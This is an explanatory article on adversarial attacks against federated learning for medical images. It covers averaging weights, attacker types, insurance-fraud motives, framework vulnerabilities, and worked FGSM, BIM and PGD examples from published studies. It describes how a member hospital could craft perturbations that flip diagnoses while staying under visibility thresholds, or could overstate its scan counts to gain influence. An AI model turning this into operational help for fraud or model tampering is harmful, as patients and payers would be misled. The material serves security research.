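# Adversarial attacks on federated learning for medical image analysis

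## How does federated training on medical images work, and where can an attacker enter?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several institutions hold separately. In medicine the institutions are usually hospitals, and the data are CT and MRI scans, microscope slides or photographs of skin. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own images and shares only the model's parameters, the numbers (often millions) that determine its output for a given image. Few hospitals have enough cases to train a good model alone, and data-protection rules generally keep them from copying patients' scans into a common database.

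An adversarial attack on such a system is a deliberate attempt to make the model perform worse, either in general or on chosen images. Some authors use the term only for images altered to fool a finished model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, uses it for any tampering, during training or use, that degrades the model. The broader sense suits federated learning better because an attacker can interfere long before the model is finished.

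### One training round

The name and the standard procedure come from researchers at Google, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, who had mobile phones in mind. Their term for a participant is a client, and a server coordinates the clients. With hospitals as clients, a round runs like this:

1. The server sends every hospital the current shared model (the global model) and the instructions for training it.
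2. Each hospital trains the model on its own images. Its software runs a small batch of images through the model, measures the error against the doctors' labels, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and goes on to the next batch. It may go through the whole local collection several times.
3. Each hospital returns its new parameters to the server. The difference between the parameters it received and the ones it returns is its update.
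4. The server averages the returned parameters. The average is the next global model, and the cycle starts again.

The averaging rule in step 4, federated averaging or FedAvg, gives more weight to hospitals with more images:

w′ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ stands for the parameters hospital k returns, nₖ for the number of images it trained on, n for the total across all hospitals, and w′ for the new global model. Because the weights nₖ/n add up to one, taking the weighted mean of the returned parameters gives the same result as adding the weighted mean of the updates to the old model.

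Suppose that a model has a single parameter, which now stands at 2.0, and that four hospitals take part.

| Hospital | Scans | Weight | Update | Weight × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.4 | +1.0 | 0.40 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | +0.8 | 0.24 |
| C | 200 | 0.2 | +1.2 | 0.24 |
| D | 100 | 0.1 | +0.6 | 0.06 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1.0 | | 0.94 |

The parameter moves by 0.94, to 2.94, whereas a plain mean of the four updates would have moved it by 0.90. The same arithmetic applies to each parameter of a real model. Since the images never leave the hospitals, the server cannot count them and must rely on the nₖ that each hospital reports.

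Averaging two neural networks often doesn't produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images. The average of two models performed badly if they had started from different random parameters, but if they had started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either model alone. Step 1 gives all participants the same starting parameters in every round. This creates a security risk, because every participant repeatedly receives the complete current model.

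### Why hospitals differ from phones

Phones in a federation are anonymous. In their survey, Avent and colleagues give a typical total of a million to ten billion devices, of which the server picks 50 to 5,000 for each round. Most phones take part once, if at all, and 5% or more of those in a round drop out. Federations of organisations have 2 to 100 clients, according to the same survey, and these have known identities and normally take part in every round. Clinical federations are at the bottom of that range. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) puts them at three to six hospitals.

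This changes what one bad participant can do. A phone among 1,000 equally weighted phones supplies a thousandth of one average and may never return. Hospital A in the example supplies 40% of the weight in every round. FedAvg also puts no limit on the size of an update, so a single corrupted hospital can, as Malkani points out, move the global model arbitrarily far. (Robust aggregation rules, which limit the influence of outliers, are an attempt to prevent this.)

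The best public picture of such federations comes from a benchmark suite. Cyffers, Grimberg and colleagues (2022), in *FLamby*, took seven healthcare datasets and split each one along lines that already existed in the data, where most earlier research had dealt out images to invented clients. Two of the seven hold tables of patient data, with four and six clients. The other five hold images:

| Dataset | Images | One client is | Clients | Total images | Largest client's share |
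|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon16 | Breast cancer tissue slides | A hospital | 2 | 399 | 60% |
| LIDC-IDRI | Lung CT | A scanner manufacturer | 4 | 1,018 | 66% |
| IXI | Brain MRI | A hospital | 3 | 566 | 55% |
| KiTS19 | Kidney CT | A hospital or group of hospitals | 6 | 96 | 31% |
| ISIC2019 | Skin lesions | An imaging system | 6 | 23,247 | 53% |

In four of the five, one client holds more than half of the images and therefore has more than half of the weight under FedAvg. The largest skin-lesion client has 12,413 images and the smallest has 439. One hospital can also appear as several clients. The skin images come from four hospitals, one of which used three imaging systems over the years and is split into three clients. In a real federation with that layout, an attacker who broke into that hospital could control three of the six clients.

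The clients' images differ in kind as well as in number, which makes the data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) separates differences in the labels, in the images themselves and in the quantity of data. Labels will differ between a cancer centre and a general hospital because their patients have different diagnoses, and images will differ between two laboratories that stain tissue differently. Cyffers and colleagues found strongly different colours in the slides of the two Camelyon16 hospitals and visible differences in brightness between the three sources of brain MRI. The two CT datasets showed no significant difference in brightness between clients, even though one of them is divided into clients by make of scanner.

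Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues warn that these differences may make it hard for software that looks for unusual updates to tell an attacker from an honest hospital with unusual patients. A disappointing model doesn't prove there was an attack either. In the FLamby benchmark, which had no attacker, federated training brought no clear benefit over local training on three of the five image datasets. On the other two, some federated methods beat local training but fell short of a model trained on the pooled images.

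### Points of entry

An attacker can get into this cycle at four places: the local data, the update, the server and the finished model.

An attacker who can write to a hospital's image archive or label file can alter the local training data, which is called data poisoning. The attacker might relabel a few hundred tumours as healthy tissue, and the hospital's software would then follow the training procedure correctly on false data. Even an attacker who doesn't control the labels, for instance because an outside panel assigns them, can sometimes do damage by altering the images alone. The server cannot check the images or the labels because it never sees them.

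Whoever controls the hospital's training computer can go further and change the update itself, which is called model poisoning. Avent and colleagues consider this more powerful than data poisoning because the attacker can ignore the prescribed training and send whatever numbers produce the desired effect. They add that an effective defence against model poisoning by an attacker who can inspect the model would also stop data poisoning. A third party on the connection between hospital and server could also alter an update in transit. Ordinary encryption and digital signatures protect against this, but they do not stop a hospital from signing its own false update.

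The server is the most valuable target because an attacker who takes it over can replace the global model and read the updates, which may reveal something about the scans behind them. Secure aggregation and differential privacy both address this leak of patient information. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates, while differential privacy clips contributions and adds noise.

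The last point where an attacker can enter is the finished model in the clinic. In an evasion attack, someone makes small changes to an image before the model classifies it, often too small for a doctor to notice. This works against models from any kind of training. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list evasion as typically an outsider's attack, but in federated learning the attacker can also be an insider who already knows the model. *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging* (Darzi, Dubost and colleagues, 2023) tests this case with an attacker that is one of three clients that trained the model together. The attacker trains honestly through all 50 rounds and uses what it has learned about the model only afterwards, so it sends no false update that anyone could detect.

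Attacks also differ in what they damage. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a standard classification published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes harm to availability, integrity and privacy. Poisoning happens during training, although the harm appears when doctors use the model. It can destroy availability by making the model too inaccurate to rely on, which routine accuracy checks usually catch. It can also violate integrity by making the model wrong on a few kinds of image that matter to the attacker, which is much harder to notice. Evasion happens after training and violates integrity without changing the model. Privacy attacks extract information, such as whether a particular patient's scan was among the training images, and need not make the model less accurate. In federated learning, they can begin during training,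 with the updates.

In a backdoor attack, a kind of poisoning, the attacker trains the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of a scan, and later puts the same mark on the image they want misread. Vassilev and colleagues note that this is the only attack in the literature that requires control of both the training data and the images at the time of use.

### What the attacker knows and wants

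Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including the training data, and a black-box attacker as one who knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit images and see the model's outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between.

A participating hospital has the model's design and all its parameters but has never seen the other hospitals' scans, so it counts as grey-box under these definitions. Avent and colleagues would call it white-box because it can inspect the current parameters, and they use "stale white-box" for an attacker with an out-of-date copy. Studies that disagree about how dangerous "white-box" attacks are may therefore have given the attacker different information. Black-box attacks are less relevant during federated training, since the server sends participants the model, but they apply to an outsider who can only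 upload scans to a diagnostic service.

The terms "targeted" and "untargeted" also mean different things for poisoning and evasion. Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's accuracy overall, while targeted poisoning changes its behaviour only on a minority of images, such as those showing one rare type of tumour. In evasion, an untargeted attacker accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a specific one. If there are only two labels, such as "tumour" and "no tumour", targeted and untargeted evasion are the same because each image has only one possible wrong label.

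### Reading an attack success rate

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of attacked images on which the attack achieves its stated effect. For Darzi and colleagues the effect is a changed label:

attack success rate = images whose predicted label changes ÷ images attacked

A model that labels every image "no tumour" has an attack success rate of zero, because altering an image cannot change its output. By this measure it is perfectly secure, even though it misses every tumour.

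The success rate should therefore be reported with clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on unaltered images. Even clean accuracy can be high for a useless model if one diagnosis dominates the test set. If 95 of 100 scans are healthy, a model that always answers "healthy" is 95% accurate. The skin-lesion data in FLamby have this problem, since the most common of the eight classes makes up 49% of the images and the rarest less than 1%. Cyffers and colleagues therefore scored models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on each class. A model that gave every image the same diagnosis would score 12.5%.

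The success rate is also hard to interpret when the model is mediocre. In Darzi and colleagues' experiment on glioma, a type of brain tumour, the clients' models classified 61.84% of unaltered images correctly on average, and the stronger version of the attack changed 63.77% of the labels. Rounded, that is 62 correct answers and 64 changed labels per 100 images. If the task has two classes, the attack could have turned all 62 correct answers wrong and corrected 2 wrong ones, leaving 2 right. It could also have corrected all 38 wrong answers and turned 26 correct ones wrong, leaving 74 right, more than before the attack. The real number is probably near the bottom of this range, since the method is built to increase the model's error, but we can't tell from the success rate alone. Counting only images that the model originally classified correctly would remove the ambiguity.

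Backdoor attacks are usually measured by their attack success rate, the share of images carrying the trigger that the model puts in the attacker's chosen class. If the attacker wants tumours to pass as healthy, a broken model that always predicts "no tumour" has an attack success rate of 100%, although nobody has planted a backdoor in it.

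## Who could attack a hospital consortium, and what would they need?

An attack success rate takes for granted that somebody attacks. Whether anyone would depends on the access they can get and on whether an easier crime would pay just as well. Five kinds of attacker are plausible enough to plan for:

| Attacker | Access needed | Likely motive | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest member hospital | None beyond membership | Billing fraud, sale of patient data | False updates, leaked data, altered images that fool the finished model |
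| Outsider on a hospital's training machine | A break-in that lasts as long as the training | Extortion, data theft | The same, without the hospital's knowledge |
| Whoever controls the server | An administrator's account or a flaw in the server's software | Data theft, sabotage | A bad model at every hospital at once, leaks from the updates |
| Someone who alters images or labels before training | Write access to one archive or label file | A grudge, or a bribe from someone who gains | A model that misreads certain images |
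| Patient, provider or claimant | The ability to submit an image | Payment | Wrong results on the submitted images |

The dishonest member starts with the most access because it already has the model. It can also raise its weight by overstating how many scans it has. If hospital D in the four-hospital example above reported 1,000 scans instead of its 100, its weight would rise from 10% to 1,000/1,900, or 53%. Plain sabotage makes little sense for a member, though, because it would also be stuck with the damaged model unless it secretly kept a better one.

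Control of the server is more valuable but usually harder to get. Wei, Zhao and colleagues write in *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence* (2026) that many eye-imaging federations will rely on academic coordinating centres or cloud services that the members trust to run things properly. Hospitals may also have to trust training code that somebody else wrote. In its January 2025 guidance on OpenFL, a federated-learning framework, Intel expects them to check that the training script won't secretly send out their data. A hospital that skips this check lets whoever controls the script run code with access to its scans.

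A technician or an outside annotator could alter labels without knowing anything about the model. Most would have no obvious motive to do so, and honest mistakes are probably a much more common source of wrong labels.

A claimant needs no contact with the federation and may not even need to edit a file. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues suggested in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) that an eye doctor could stick a computed pattern on the camera lens so that software would read every photograph as diseased. They tested such patterns digitally on eye, chest and skin images. Patterns computed on a separate model of the same design cut the target model's accuracy below 10% on all three tasks.

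### The fraud argument

Money is the motive with the most evidence. The standard version of the argument comes from *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*. American insurers process billions of claims a year, and they want to minimise these claims while providers want to maximise them. Many doctors and hospitals already shape their claims to get more money, for example by upcoding, which means billing for a more expensive service related to the one they performed. The article puts medical fraud as a whole at $250 billion.

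Some of this shaping is not clearly fraud. The Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers tend to reject that combination. It recommended billing for the component diseases, such as high blood pressure, instead. Doctors who follow this advice leave out a true diagnosis but don't add a false one.

Insurers respond with automated fraud detectors, and by 2019 many were starting to ask for images as proof. Suppose an insurer pays for removing a mole only if its software classifies the mole as malignant. A cheat might first send a photograph of another patient's melanoma. If the insurer starts checking that photographs show the right patient, the cheat might instead alter the patient's own photograph imperceptibly. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues showed that this can work. Their model classified the original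 photograph of a harmless mole as benign with more than 99% confidence, and the altered photograph as malignant with 100% confidence.

Like providers, drug companies and insurers can have a motive. A company running a drug trial could alter the scans taken after treatment to make its drug look effective. An insurer that must pay for surgery whenever software confirms a diagnosis could alter mildly positive images to avoid paying.

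Darzi and colleagues extend the argument to federations, where a hospital that helped to train a model has a copy of it and could use that copy to fool "any hospital or insurance company that uses that model". But this works as fraud only if a payer uses the consortium's model. If the hospitals use it only to read their own patients' scans, a member gains nothing by fooling its own copy and would have to get an altered image into another hospital, perhaps with a referral. Their attack success rate is also a poor measure of fraud, because it counts every changed label, while a hospital that wants to bill for tumours profits only when the model labels a healthy scan as a tumour.

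### Cheaper ways to cheat

Most medical fraud needs no machine learning. Some anaesthetists exaggerate how long their patients were under anaesthesia. A dermatologist in Florida performed more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures and received a 22-year prison sentence. In Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), Finlayson similarly dismissed the idea of a malicious doctor manipulating cancer diagnoses: "There's way more effective ways to kill a ..."

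Altering an image makes sense only where simpler fraud, such as swapping in a different image, is likely to fail. Retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images can often identify the patient, so an insurer could expose a swap by comparing a new image with the patient's earlier ones or by searching for the same image in past submissions. An altered image would pass both checks because it still shows the right patient. If the fraudster picks borderline cases, on which specialists disagree, a reviewing doctor can't easily show that the diagnosis is wrong. Rotating a photograph by a particular angle is sometimes enough to fool a classifier, and a dermatologist could do this by turning the camera when taking the picture.

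The fraud argument is therefore a forecast. It applies where a payer acts on the software's reading without a doctor's review and also checks whose image it has. Even then, it supports worrying about evasion more than poisoning. A hospital that wants to inflate its bills could train honestly and alter its own images afterwards. If it poisoned the model instead, it would have to get the false behaviour through the averaging and would risk harming other hospitals' patients before it had earned anything.

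### Do researchers assume unrealistic attackers?

Much of the research on poisoning assumes an attacker with enormous resources. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) notes that leading attack studies gave the attacker up to 25% of the clients, and defence studies up to 50%. For Google's phone keyboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. The paper puts the realistic limit at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device. With plain averaging and 0.1% of clients poisoning their data, accuracy on a standard set of small photographs fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%.

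For federations of organisations, they consider model poisoning so improbable that they didn't test it. An intruder would have to break into a bank or hospital with professionally maintained software and stay there for a long time. A dishonest member would be breaking a contract and risking prosecution. They did test data poisoning with 50 organisations, again under plain averaging, and found that it had no impact.

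These percentages don't carry over to a small consortium. One bad hospital in a consortium of four is 25% of the clients, a share that would require 250 million phones. Random selection also protects systems that train on phones. In the photograph experiment, the server picked 25 of 1,000 clients per round, so a single bad client would take part in one round out of 40 on average, whereas a hospital normally takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the result of the 50-organisation test to the very large number of honest participants, but a consortium of four under attack has at most three.

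This reply shows that one compromised hospital would matter, but not that anyone is likely to compromise one. Contracts and criminal law probably do deter a member whose name is on every update. The argument that professionals maintain the systems is less convincing, because hospital software is hard to update. Finlayson and colleagues note that in 2013 most American hospitals still coded diagnoses with a system published in 1978, although its successor had come out in 1990. Shejwalkar and colleagues also argue that ordinary data breaches are no precedent for poisoning, because the intruders steal information without changing the infrastructure. Ransomware is a counterexample because it encrypts a hospital's files, although ransomware attackers reveal themselves and a poisoner has to stay hidden.

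Their conclusions also cover only untargeted poisoning. They acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor even in a federation with state-of-the-art defences. Their results therefore offer little reassurance to a consortium that worries more about one rare tumour than about overall accuracy.

### Software flaws and real incidents

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that working systems are adequately protected against standard attacks. The record of NVIDIA FLARE, a software kit for building federations, gives some reason to doubt this. Two advisories from the summer of 2022, GitLab's *CVE-2022-31604* (2022) and *CVE-2022-34668* (2022) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describe flaws that could let an attacker run programs remotely without special privileges. Both flaws involved pickle, a Python format for turning data into bytes for storage or sending. Loading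 pickled data from a stranger is dangerous because it can contain commands that the receiving computer then executes. INCIBE lists the second flaw, from August, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. *NVIDIA Nvflare*, a page on the vulnerability tracker stack.watch, lists three flaws in 2022 and none from 2023 to 2025.

Three more became public on 28 April 2026, all in versions before 2.7.2:

- NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026), with a severity of 9.8, concerns the Dashboard's system for managing users. Someone without a login could get past its access checks, tamper with data and run code.
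- NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026), at 8.8, is the same general type of weakness as the two from 2022. A user with few privileges could run code by sending a malicious message.
- Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-24204* (2026), at 6.5, could let a user with few privileges obtain confidential information.

Flaws like these make the attacker types in the table less distinct, because a member with an ordinary account, or an outsider with none, might be able to take over someone else's machine, and in the worst case the server. Searches found no advisories for Flower, another open-source framework, but that may only mean that fewer people have looked for flaws in it.

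CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation of the April flaws, but it assessed the two most serious ones only a day after publication. Attackers do exploit flaws in other machine-learning software. On 19 August 2026, CISA added a flaw in MLflow, a general tool for managing machine-learning projects, to its list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026).

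The studies and advisories described here include no documented attack on a working medical federation. In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that cutting-edge adversarial attacks had "yet to be found" anywhere in health care. This is only weakly reassuring, partly because there has been little to attack. Wei and colleagues report, for instance, that most federated systems for eye imaging have not yet gone through prospective clinical validation. A modest attack could also go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that would have reached 85% accuracy but reaches only 78% to 82% under attack. Its owners have no unattacked version to compare it with, so they assume the lower accuracy is the best they can get.

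### Faults that look like attacks

Even if the owners noticed, they couldn't conclude that somebody had attacked them. Researchers call any client that sends arbitrary updates Byzantine, whether the cause is malice or a malfunction. Shejwalkar and colleagues see no difference, for the purpose of detection, between an untargeted attack and a system failure.

A label-mapping error can produce the same training data as a deliberate attack. Suppose three hospitals code "no tumour" as 0 and "tumour" as 1, while a fourth does the reverse and nobody converts its file. A textbook label-flipping attack replaces each label y with C − 1 − y, where C is the (even) number of classes. With two classes, this swaps the 0s and 1s, as the fourth hospital did by accident. A hospital that swapped its labels deliberately would train on an identical file, so no analysis of the updates could distinguish the attack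 from the mistake.

Smaller errors can look like targeted poisoning. Finlayson and colleagues counted diabetic eye disease of grade 2 or worse as needing referral. If one clinic in a federation set the threshold at grade 1, it would mislabel only its grade 1 patients, and the model would mostly misclassify similar patients. Wei and colleagues report that grading standards and referral thresholds do differ between screening programmes.

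A miscalibrated scanner corrupts the images but not the labels. If it makes every scan too bright, local training adapts the model to overly bright scans, and the hospital's update may stand out from the others in size or direction, as a false update might. The update from a hospital with a different make of camera can stand out in the same way even when nothing is wrong.

To find the cause of a strange update, someone has to go back to the hospital. One useful test is to repeat the local training on a clean machine with the original files and settings. If the strange update comes back, the problem is probably in the data. If it doesn't, something interfered with the software or the update. Hospitals have good reason to run such checks even if nobody attacks them, because scanners drift and databases change. But a method that reliably catches faults may still miss an attack, because an attacker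 who knows the checks can adapt to them.

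## Can one participating hospital craft images that fool the others?

A hospital can train honestly, sending no unusual updates that others could trace, and still have a working copy of the model at the end. It can use that copy to calculate which small changes to a scan will produce a wrong answer. If the other hospitals run the same model, the altered scan will produce the same wrong answer there. The attack is harder when the hospitals' copies differ, for instance because each hospital has trained its copy further on its own patients.

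### Calculating a harmful change

Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and computes how the error would change if each pixel's value changed slightly. This gives one number per pixel. Together these numbers are called the gradient, written ∇ₓL(x, y), where x is the image, y its correct label and L the error.

The simplest way to use it is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

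x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel gets lighter or darker by exactly ε, whichever increases the error. The perturbation size ε is the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel. If black is 0 and white is 1, an ε of 0.03 is about 8 of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file.

Suppose a toy model reads four pixels, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and subtracts 1.1. A positive score means "tumour". To hide a tumour, the attacker has to lower the score, which means darkening the pixels with positive weights and lightening the others:

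| Pixel | Original value | Weight | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +2 | −0.03 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −1 | +0.03 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.80 | +1 | −0.03 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.40 | −1 | +0.03 | 0.43 |

The score falls from 0.10 to −0.05, and the answer changes to "no tumour".

Real scans are easier to attack than small images because they have more pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the limit ε on the change to each pixel stays the same however large the image is, while the effects on the score add up. If a model scores a 100 × 100 pixel scan with a weighted sum in which every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, moving all 10,000 pixels by 0.03 in the harmful direction shifts the score by 3. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by only 0.03. A neural network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that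 it behaves enough like one for the same attack to work.

FGSM takes one big step in a direction that is strictly correct only at the original image, since a network's gradient changes as the pixels change. The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

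xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The clip function keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. In the four-pixel example, three steps of 0.01 produce the same altered image as FGSM because the toy model's weights never change. On a real photograph classifier, Kurakin and colleagues found that BIM lowered accuracy more than FGSM when ε was below 48 grey levels.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is BIM with a random starting point inside the ε limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images and reached very similar errors every time. They conjecture that no other attack using only gradients will do much better, which is why PGD became the standard test. The error also levelled off after a few steps.

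It can level off only if the steps can take a pixel all the way to the ε limit. Kurakin and colleagues chose more than enough steps for this. With an ε of 0.05 and steps of 0.001, a pixel needs at least 50 steps to reach the limit, so an attack with fewer steps is weaker than its ε suggests.

### What membership adds

All three methods need the model's parameters, which the server sends to every member in every round. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues conclude in their survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that federated learning therefore increases the need for defences against white-box evasion. An outsider would have to train a substitute model, calculate the changes on it, and hope that they also fool the real one. An attack's transferability is how often this works.

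In *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022) compared inside and outside attackers in simulated federations of 40 clients. The insider ran ten steps of PGD on the shared FedAvg model. The outsider did the same on a separate model trained with FedAvg from a different random start. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the shared model's accuracy fell from 93% to 0% under the insider's attack and to 2% under the outsider's. It fell from 78% to 0% and 13%, respectively, on celebrity photographs, and from 61% to 0% and 25% on fake-news detection.

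The insider always did better, but not by much on CIFAR-10. This outsider was unusually well equipped because it could develop its attack on a model trained by a whole federation. An outsider without comparable data would probably do worse.

### Three simulated hospitals

Darzi and colleagues tested insider attacks on medical images. They split public data among three simulated hospitals: 1,437 brain MRI images for detecting meningioma (a tumour of the membranes around the brain), 1,426 for detecting glioma, and 2,150 images of lymph-node tissue for detecting cancer. The images were small, at 100 × 100 pixels for MRI and 96 × 96 for tissue. Each hospital took a turn as the attacker, with 100 test images per task, and none of them tampered with the training.

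The training procedure in the study included differential privacy, and the server added separate noise to each hospital's copy of the model. The attacker's model was therefore similar, but not identical, to those of the other two hospitals. Under plain FedAvg, all three hospitals would have ended up with the same model, and any image that fooled one hospital's copy would have fooled the others.

| Task | Clean accuracy | Success, 20 PGD steps | Success, 40 PGD steps |
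|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 84.1% | 27.5% | 33.0% |
| Glioma | 61.8% | 51.8% | 63.8% |
| Lymph-node tissue | 77.0% | 61.0% | 82.3% |

An attack again counts as successful if it changes the label to any other label. The success rates are averages over all clients, which seems to include the attacker's own copy of the model, so success against the other two hospitals was probably somewhat lower. Attacks on tissue images worked better than attacks on MRI throughout (the next section covers why image types differ).

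An attacker can test every altered image on its own copy of the model and use only those that work. Darzi and colleagues measured how often such preselected images also fooled another hospital's model, counting only images that the other model had classified correctly before they were altered. The rates were 82% to 91% for FGSM and 75% to 84% for PGD. These rates are more worrying than the success rates in the table, because a fraudster who can choose among many scans needs only a few good ones.

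PGD fooled more models overall, but the FGSM images that passed the preselection transferred at least as well. This may be because FGSM always changes every pixel by the full ε, so an image that fools one copy of the model often does so by a wide margin.

In the same team's follow-up, *The Hidden Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Medical Federated Learning* (Darzi, Dubost and colleagues, 2023), attacks with an ε of 0.01 had markedly low success rates. Success rose with larger values of ε and then levelled off, and the best range was 0.03 to 0.05. The best step size was 0.007 for MRI in the first study, with ε at 0.03, and 0.005 in the follow-up. Attacks with much larger steps transferred less well. Between the extremes, step size made little difference except on glioma.

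### Did the attack reach full strength?

The follow-up reprints the success rates in the table above and reports that the attacks used an ε of 0.05 and a step size of 0.001. Twenty steps can move a pixel by at most 0.02, and 40 steps by 0.04, so both fall short of the 0.05 limit. The random start doesn't make up the difference, because it moves a pixel in the wrong direction as often as in the right one. With the margin that Kurakin and colleagues allowed, the attack would have needed about 63 steps. With the follow-up's best step size of 0.005, it could have reached the limit in ten.

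Doubling the steps thus doubled both the computing time and the distance a pixel could travel. Darzi and colleagues conclude from their table that the attack's power grows in line with computation. But if Mądry and colleagues are right that the error levels off quickly, an attack at full strength should gain little from extra steps. This attack gained 21 percentage points on tissue images, which suggests that it had not yet reached full strength.

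The transfer rates suggest the same. About 84% of the meningioma images that fooled the attacker's copy of the model under PGD also fooled another hospital's copy. If that figure and the 33% success rate come from the same settings, the attack fooled the attacker's copy on only about 37% of images. That is oddly low for an attacker who can compute that copy's gradient, and Kim and colleagues' insiders brought accuracy down to zero.

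The glioma models' low clean accuracy and the small samples also make the exact numbers uncertain. A rate of 33% on 100 images has a margin of error of about ±9 points. Rotating the attacker gives up to 300 images per task, which would narrow the margin to about ±5 points, but the meningioma gain from 27.5% to 33.0% is no bigger than that.

A more recent medical study, *Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026), simulated five hospitals that shared a model built on CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The attacker had full access to the model at one hospital. The attack again fell short of ε, because BIM's ten steps were too small to reach it in any of the three settings. The table shows the FedAvg model's accuracy under attack; its accuracy on clean images was 90.1% for CT images of organs and 84.7% for bowel tissue.

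| ε | Furthest BIM could move a pixel | CT, FGSM | CT, BIM | Tissue, FGSM | Tissue, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 66.3% | 74.2% | 28.5% | 32.0% |
| 0.03 | 0.010 | 56.3% | 62.8% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.030 | 53.7% | 48.7% | 18.9% | 12.7% |

BIM, supposedly the stronger method, did less damage than a single step of FGSM in three of the six comparisons. But it did more damage when both attacks could change a pixel by at most 0.01 (the second row for BIM and the first for FGSM). In those rows, BIM left the model with 62.8% accuracy on CT, compared with 66.3% under FGSM, and 19.3% on tissue, compared with 28.5%. On a third dataset, of kidney cells, BIM was stronger in every setting and brought accuracy close to zero.

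Fime and colleagues also estimated whether the alterations would be visible. They scored the altered images with an index of structural similarity, on which 1 means identical, and counted 0.85 or more as imperceptible. With an ε of 0.01, the CT, bowel and kidney cell images all met that threshold. With 0.03, only the kidney cell images fell below it, and with 0.05 all three did. Darzi and colleagues had judged by eye that distortion was limited when ε was below 0.05. The index doesn't establish whether a pathologist would notice the changes, but the results suggest that an attacker who has to get past a human reader would want to keep ε well under 0.05.

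The published success rates for medical images therefore probably understate how often a participating hospital could fool the others at a given ε. They may also have been measured at a larger ε than a careful attacker would risk.

### Reusing what earlier rounds revealed

A member receives the intermediate versions of the model as well as the final one. In the follow-up, the attacker took part in training normally but used the versions from the final five or ten rounds to prepare a pattern of changes, which it updated whenever a new global model arrived. After training, it started the attack from this pattern instead of a random point.

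With ten rounds of preparation and a single PGD step, the attack's success rate rose to 63.9% on meningioma, 70.6% on glioma and 90.9% on lymph-node tissue, all higher than with 40 ordinary steps. The calculation took 0.2 to 0.4 seconds per batch of images, compared with 7 to 11 seconds for the 40 steps.

However, the comparison isn't fair. A single step of 0.001 hardly changes the image, so the prepared pattern must have caused almost all of the effect. That pattern could use the full 0.05, while ordinary PGD could add only 0.02 or 0.04, so part of the advantage may come from a bigger change to the image. The timing also seems to leave out the preparation, which took place during training. Someone who wants to alter a few scans for money can wait ten seconds, so speed matters little here.

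There is better evidence in the tests with other step sizes, some of which were large enough for ordinary PGD to reach the limit. The prepared pattern still helped against the other hospitals, mostly on glioma. This makes sense, because a pattern that has worked on several versions of a model is more likely to work on one more. The transfer rates of preselected images are less clear:

| Task | FGSM | FGSM, 5 rounds | FGSM, 10 rounds | PGD | PGD, 5 rounds | PGD, 10 rounds |
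|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 84.8% | 86.3% | 84.0% | 83.7% | 84.3% | 84.2% |
| Glioma | 82.3% | 87.1% | 90.0% | 74.9% | 83.6% | 82.3% |
| Lymph-node tissue | 90.7% | 84.8% | 86.0% | 79.9% | 86.8% | 86.9% |

Darzi and colleagues write that the method "simply increases transferability", but 3 of the 12 rates are lower with preparation than without it. Several of the other differences are too small to distinguish from chance with samples of this size.

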